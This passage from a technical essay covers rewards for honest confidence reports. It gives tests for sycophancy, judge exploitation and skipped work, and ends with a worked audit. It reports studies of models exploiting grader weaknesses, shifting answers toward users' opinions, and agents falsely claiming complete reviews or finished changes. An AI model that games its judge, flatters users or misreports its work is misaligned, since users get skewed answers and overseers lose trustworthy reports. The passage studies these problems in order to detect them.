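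The effect did not carry over reliably to other models. With an ordinary prompt, flips fell by 9 points in one of four other models, using a checkpoint the researchers picked by hand, and rose by 1 to 3 points in the other three. One of those three started at only 10%, which left less to correct. Each result comes from a single training run.

### When the reward peaks at the judge's belief

The steepness of the reward matters little if the reward is highest for something other than the truthful answer. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a popular claim is false but 80% sure that the judge believes it. If answers that match the judge's opinion earn 1 and others earn 0, the model expects 0.8 for endorsing the claim and 0.2 for saying it is false. As with the lenient grader in an earlier section, a larger reward only increases how much the model expects to lose by being honest.

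Abstention rewards have the same weakness. Kalai and colleagues note that judge models sometimes accept long wrong answers. If a judge accepts a fifth of wrong answers and the confidence threshold t is 0.75, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining once the model's confidence exceeds about 0.69.

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such judges, for models that answer with a single value instead of a probability. The first concerns learnable mistakes, where the model can predict that the judge's opinion will differ from the model's own best guess. If the judge makes such mistakes during training, every model that earns the highest possible reward in all situations gives the judge's answer instead of its own. The second result, the impossibility theorem from the first section, assumes that the judge errs only outside training and that training does not select among the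 models that perform perfectly in it, including one that imitates the judge.

Both results assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. The first result also assumes that the model's answer does not affect anything else that determines the reward, such as the judge's opinion.

That last assumption can be disputed, because a confession can change the judge's opinion. In the word-count experiment, the judge missed the miscounted sentences when it read the answer alone, but could confirm the fault once the confession pointed to it. The model learned to exploit the judge's weakness in its answers but not in its confessions. This evidence comes from one kind of task, in which the fault is easy to check. A model could also use its confession to mislead the judge, and that might be the easier way to earn the reward when checking is hard.

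The impossibility theorem covers what training may produce but doesn't give the probability of each outcome. Real training favors some outcomes because it starts from a particular model and tends to find nearby solutions first. With the truth serum, for example, the reward is the same whether the model always tells the truth or always states the opposite of what it believes, so the reward alone can't select honesty. Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to keep the model truthful because the starting model is already close to truthful and mixtures of the two patterns earn less than either. A developer who relies on this argument should have evidence that the starting model is honest on the kind of question at issue.

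Random mistakes by the judge are less serious than mistakes the model can learn. If a judge reverses its verdict at random 20% of the time, a model with a belief of 0.9 has an expected reward of 0.74 for the honest answer and 0.26 for the other. The honest answer is still best, but its lead falls from 0.80 to 0.48. A larger reward or more data can make up for this loss.

The objection is therefore strongest where the judge has to rely on its own assessment, as with contested claims or work that is hard to check. In those cases, the developer should first correct the judge or give it better evidence. For questions with reliable answer keys, and for faults that are easy to confirm once the model admits them, the reward probably peaks near the honest answer. The remaining problem in those cases is a small bias that the reward barely penalizes.

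## Testing for small biases that the reward does not show

A developer can't find a small bias by watching the reward curve. At a belief of 0.7, a truthful model has an average Brier loss of 0.21, and a model that always reports 0.8 has an average loss of 0.22. (The loss is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.) If the overstating model became right 72.4% of the time and still reported a probability 0.10 too high, its loss would also be 0.21, so a slight gain in accuracy can conceal the whole bias. Even with equal accuracy, if each model answers its own set of questions, the difference between 0.21 and 0.22 reaches two standard errors only after about 4,400 questions per model.

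More sensitive tests compare confidence with accuracy, change the user's opinion while keeping the question the same, or change the value of extra work.

### Average confidence and accuracy

The simplest test subtracts the success rate from the average stated confidence. The number of outcomes it needs follows the formula given earlier for training noise. A bias of d reaches two standard errors of the success rate after n outcomes, where

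n = 4p(1 − p)/d².

For p = 0.7 this gives:

| Bias | Outcomes needed | Brier reward lost per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 84 | 0.0100 |
| 0.05 | 336 | 0.0025 |
| 0.02 | 2,100 | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | 8,400 | 0.0001 |

With these sample sizes, a test that requires a gap of two standard errors detects a real bias only about half the time, because chance lowers the measured gap as often as it raises it. Detecting the bias 80% of the time requires about twice as many outcomes. Each outcome should come from a different question, since repeated answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together.

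A gap doesn't prove that the reports are dishonest, because the model may be faithfully reporting a mistaken belief.

### What binned calibration error hides

The average gap misses a model that reports probabilities that are too high on some questions and too low on others, so researchers usually report a binned calibration error. Turtel and colleagues, for example, sort forecasts into ten ranges, take the absolute gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each range, and average the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more forecasts.

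Errors can still cancel within a bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the example of a model that reports 0.25 and 0.75 equally often for events that all have a probability of 0.5. Every report is off by 0.25, but a single bin covering both shows an error of 0.

More bins reduce this problem but leave fewer outcomes in each. In *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, Kipnis (2026) calculates the maximum number of bins for testing models that forecast a whole range of outcomes, such as tomorrow's temperature. With 5,000 outcomes and a calibration error of 0.127 on his scale, a test can use up to 303 bins before the combined risk of a false alarm and a missed error exceeds 10%. This maximum is proportional to the fourth power of the error, so halving the error lowers it to about 19 bins.

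Binned error also has an upward bias, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy count as errors in either direction. If 1,000 reports are spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model gets an average error of about 0.03. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the number of bins that minimises the estimator's bias grows with the sample size. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) corrects the estimate for chance gaps, so that the number of samples needed is proportional to the square root of the number of bins rather than to the number of bins.

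Neither correction helps with sycophancy. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly over the scale, and it adds 0.10 to its reports for enthusiastic users and subtracts 0.10 for doubtful ones, who are equally common. Half of its reports of 0.70 then come from beliefs of 0.60 and half from beliefs of 0.80, so 70% of those answers are right. Every bin, however narrow, looks perfectly calibrated except near the ends of the scale. To detect the bias, the developer has to calculate the gap separately for each kind of user.

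### Asking the same question with a different opinion

A paired test gives the model the same question with and without the user's opinion and measures how much the report changes. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) points out that agreement isn't sycophancy if the model would have given the same answer without the opinion.

The test needs no outcomes, so randomness in whether answers are right adds no noise. Suppose the change in the report varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.07. An average shift of 0.02 would reach two standard errors after about 50 pairs, compared with 2,100 outcomes in the calibration test. An average shift of 0.01 lowers the Brier reward by only 0.0001, but it would reach two standard errors after about 200 pairs, compared with 8,400 outcomes.

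The two prompts must differ only in the opinion. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that SycEval, a benchmark that scripts objections to a model's answers, breaks this rule. SycEval reported that models give in more often when the objection comes before their answer than when it comes after. But in the two weakest of its four kinds of objection, only the version placed before the answer named an alternative answer. Naming one raised the share of responses that matched the user's claim by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both versions named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

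Just moving a formatting instruction from the objection to the question made one small model give in 19.0 percentage points more often and another 7.8 points less often, on the same 36 questions. Gupta and colleagues sample 20 responses per prompt, because a tester who looks only at the most likely answer may never see a model give in, even if it does so 20% of the time.

One way to keep the prompts alike is to compare opposite opinions. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) did this with six models on moral conflicts, pairs of written answers and debate questions. Its score divides how often a model takes a position when the user leans towards it by how often it does when the user leans away, then takes the base-10 logarithm. On the moral conflicts, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which correspond to ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3. Opinions expressed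 with certainty generally had more effect than tentative ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly below zero on the debate questions, so it moved away from users' opinions, which is also a bias.

Many tests, including the flip rate that Mytsyk and colleagues used, count only complete reversals. A model that lowers its confidence from 0.80 to 0.60 has not reversed its answer, so it passes. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) adds that a single flip rate doesn't separate cases by whether the model was right at first and whether the user was right, even though giving in to a correct user improves the answer.

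In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure partial shifts in ordinary prose. For each of 349 claims, they generated 32 prompts written as if from users with different attitudes. Two judge models estimated what probability each prompt and each response expressed for the claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the response's log-odds against the prompt's.

Among leading models in August 2026, scores in conversation ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5, which was not significantly different from 0, to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7. Suppose a model expresses a probability of 0.70 to a neutral user, and the user's own belief rises from 0.5 to 0.9. With a score of 7, the model's stated probability would rise to 0.73, lowering a Brier reward by only 0.001. With a score of 28, it would rise to 0.81, lowering the reward by about 0.013.

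Every model scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a sign that contained an exaggerated health statistic. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70. A developer who tests models only with questions would miss much of the problem.

The choice of judge hardly changed the rankings, but it did change the scores. Used alone, one judge gave scores 6 to 34 points higher on these tasks than the other did. The scores are therefore better for comparing versions of a model, with the same judges and prompts, than for estimating an exact shift.

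### Telling flattery from reasonable updating

A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model should sometimes change its report in response. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this with a third version of each prompt. The model estimates a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with the opinion of a named third person, then with the same opinion stated as the user's own. The difference between the last two estimates measures the extra weight the model gives to the opinion when it is the user's.

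Two small models differed greatly in how much the user's opinion affected them beyond the effect of a third person's opinion. Stating the user's opinion raised GPT-4o mini's log-odds by 0.398, but a third person's opinion accounted for 0.323 of that. The user's opinion raised Llama 3.2 3B's log-odds by 0.551, while a third person's opinion slightly lowered them. From a starting report of 0.70, the total increases correspond to reports of about 0.78 and 0.80, so a test without the third-person version would have rated the models as similar.

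By Bayes' rule, if a source is right with probability r whichever answer is true, and its errors are independent of the model's, its opinion should move the model's log-odds by ln(r/(1 − r)). A source that is right half the time should have no effect. If a source that is right 80% of the time disagrees with the model's answer, the model's probability for that answer should fall from 0.70 to 0.37. GPT-4o mini's total shift would be correct for a source that is right about 60% of the time. That accuracy may be reasonable to assume for an informed user, but not for one who is guessing.

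Atwell and colleagues use the same rule to check how models handle evidence. They ask the model for the probability of a claim before the evidence, and for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. Suppose the answers are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.25. The evidence is twice as likely if the claim is true, so the odds should double from 1.5 to 3, which is a probability of 0.75. If the model reports 0.83 after the user adds an unsupported opinion, it has overshot by 0.08.

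The average error under this check can hide sycophancy. For GPT-4o mini, the user's opinion reduced the average error by 0.012. In cases where the model had already moved too far and then moved further towards the user, the error rose by 0.097. Where it had moved too little, the same kind of shift reduced the error by 0.104, because it happened to bring the model's reports closer to the Bayesian answer.

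A model can also pass a sycophancy test by rarely changing its answers, even when they are wrong. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopted a suggestion from the user and the same suggestion from a source described as trustworthy. On half the questions, the suggestion was correct and the model's first answer was wrong. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the trustworthy source 27%. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78% of the time and the trustworthy source 98%. Opus 5 looks far better if the test includes only the user's suggestions, but it also ignored most of the correct suggestions. Prompts and other adjustments that reduced sycophancy had a similar side effect.

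Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also told models that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false claim had about the same effect as before, which they take as evidence that models mostly give claims too much weight rather than seek approval. Rewards for agreement could still have caused the habit, because a trained habit can persist when there is nobody to please. In practice, developers should include a reliable source in every paired test and require the model to keep responding to it.

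### Testing whether the model does enough work

A model that checks too little can pass both kinds of test, because it honestly reports a poorly informed belief. The developer can test for this by varying the resources checking requires, or its difficulty, and counting how often the model checks.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) describes a suitable task. An agent knows the probability that each of several bags holds a prize, and can either inspect a bag or guess. Each inspection multiplies the prize by a discount factor. If the prize is in one of two bags, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, an immediate guess earns 0.6 on average, and one inspection followed by a certain guess earns the discount factor. The agent should therefore inspect if the factor is 0.9 and guess if it is 0.5, and an agent that does the same thing in both cases is following a habit.

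Telling a model what each call costs can change that habit. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), doing so raised Claude Haiku 4.5's combined score for results and costs by 0.154 over 200 questions, though fixes to formatting problems contributed a little to the gain. A price in the prompt tests whether the model can weigh costs. To learn how a training charge affects the model, the developer has to compare pilot runs with different charges. By the coin-toss formula in the section on effort, cutting the charge to a quarter should double the number of checks.

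The number of checks alone is a poor measure of useful work. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), agents that had a tool for verifying their code used it in nearly every attempt, so whether they checked would not have distinguished one attempt from another. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher effort settings led to more self-checking but not reliably better results.

For a more direct test, the developer makes the model do one more check and compares the value of that check with the penalty for it. Under the Brier score, the value is the average squared change in an honest report, as the section on effort explained. From this, the developer has to subtract the variation between repeated reports made without a new check.

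For longer tasks, the developer should compare the model's account of its work with a record of what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and recorded which files they opened. Reading a single distinctive line counted as opening a file, yet the models left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final response was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. It claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and did not mention the unopened files in 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

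These figures separate skipped work from dishonest reporting. An agent that skips files and says so needs a stronger incentive to do the work. If it conceals the gap, the reward for its report also needs to improve. An agent can also open the right files and still report unfinished work as complete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that updated a form, passed a build test and reported that all changes were in place, although other controls on the same page still lacked the requested menu.

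### From symptom to cause

The developer should also run the tests on the starting model, because a bias found after training may have existed before it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy in three open models at each stage of training. After supervised training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

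Later training stages can still make a model agree with users more often. The model OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after a further stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. A developer who blamed human preferences for this increase without testing each stage would have tried to fix the wrong stage.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | First remedy |
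|---|---|---|---|
| Reports follow users' opinions more after training than before | Competing pull | The shift shrinks when the honesty reward grows | Remove the bonus or subtract an estimate of it |
| The bias existed before training and has only partly faded | Starting model | It shrinks with a lower KL penalty or longer training | Lower the KL penalty, or first teach a wider range of reports |
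| Reports move towards 0 and 1 while accuracy stays the same | Group normalisation | A short run without division by the standard deviation removes the drift | Turn off the division |
| Reports match the grader's verdicts but not a careful recheck | Judge error | A larger honesty reward doesn't help | Correct the grader or give it better evidence |
| Reports are calibrated, but one more check often changes them | Lack of effort | The value of a check exceeds its charge | Lower the charge for useful checks |
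| Errors are concentrated in one part of the scale | Flat or lopsided scoring rule | A pilot with the Brier score reduces them | Add steepness in that range |

Several causes can operate at once, so each confirming run should change only one setting. The last row includes the unequal penalties that Tan and colleagues studied.

### A worked audit

Suppose a developer trained a model with a Brier reward at k = 1 and a small reward from a human preference model, without group normalisation or a KL penalty, until the reward stopped rising. The developer takes 600 new questions, records one answer from the model to each, and asks the model for its confidence in that answer three times, once with no opinion from the user, once with the user approving of the answer, and once with the user doubting it. In the last two prompts, the user says the opinion is only a guess, so it should not affect the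 model's confidence. Of the 600 answers, 420 are right, a success rate of 0.700 with a standard error of 0.019.

| Prompt | Average confidence | Gap from success rate | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| User approves | 0.730 | +0.030 | 1.6 |
| User doubts | 0.680 | −0.020 | −1.1 |
| All three | 0.703 | +0.003 | 0.2 |

The model passes the calibration test, even for each kind of user separately. Shifts of this size are also too small to detect in the Brier loss, because they add about 0.0004 to an average loss with a standard error of about 0.007.

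The paired test, however, shows that the model is sycophantic. The change between prompts has a standard deviation of 0.08 across questions, so its average has a standard error of 0.0033. The increase of 0.030 is nine standard errors, and the decrease of 0.020 is six.

The developer next checks that the model still responds to good evidence. The developer takes questions where the model reported about 0.70 and adds a reference source, described as right 80% of the time, that disagrees with the answer. The report should fall to 0.37, and it falls to 0.41, so the model doesn't resist all new evidence. Any fix should preserve this response.

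To test whether the model is making too little effort, the developer makes it do one more check on every question. The average squared change in its reports is 0.0036, but the same measure is 0.0032 when the model repeats its reports without a new check. The extra check is therefore worth about 0.0004, less than the 0.002 training penalty for making it, so lack of effort is not the problem.

The starting model shifted by only 0.010 in each direction, so the effect grew during training. By the shift formula, the increase of 0.030 when the user approves implies a pull of 2 × 0.030 = 0.06 under this reward, and the decrease when the user doubts implies a pull of −0.04. In a pilot run with twice the honesty reward, the increase fell to 0.016, close to the predicted 0.015. If the increase had come from a grader that sided with the user, doubling the reward would have left it unchanged.

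The developer concludes that a competing incentive, probably from the preference model, causes the shift. The developer then subtracts 0.06·q from the reward when the user approves, adds 0.04·q when the user doubts, retrains the model and repeats the paired test. With 600 questions, a remaining shift of 0.007 would be about two standard errors.
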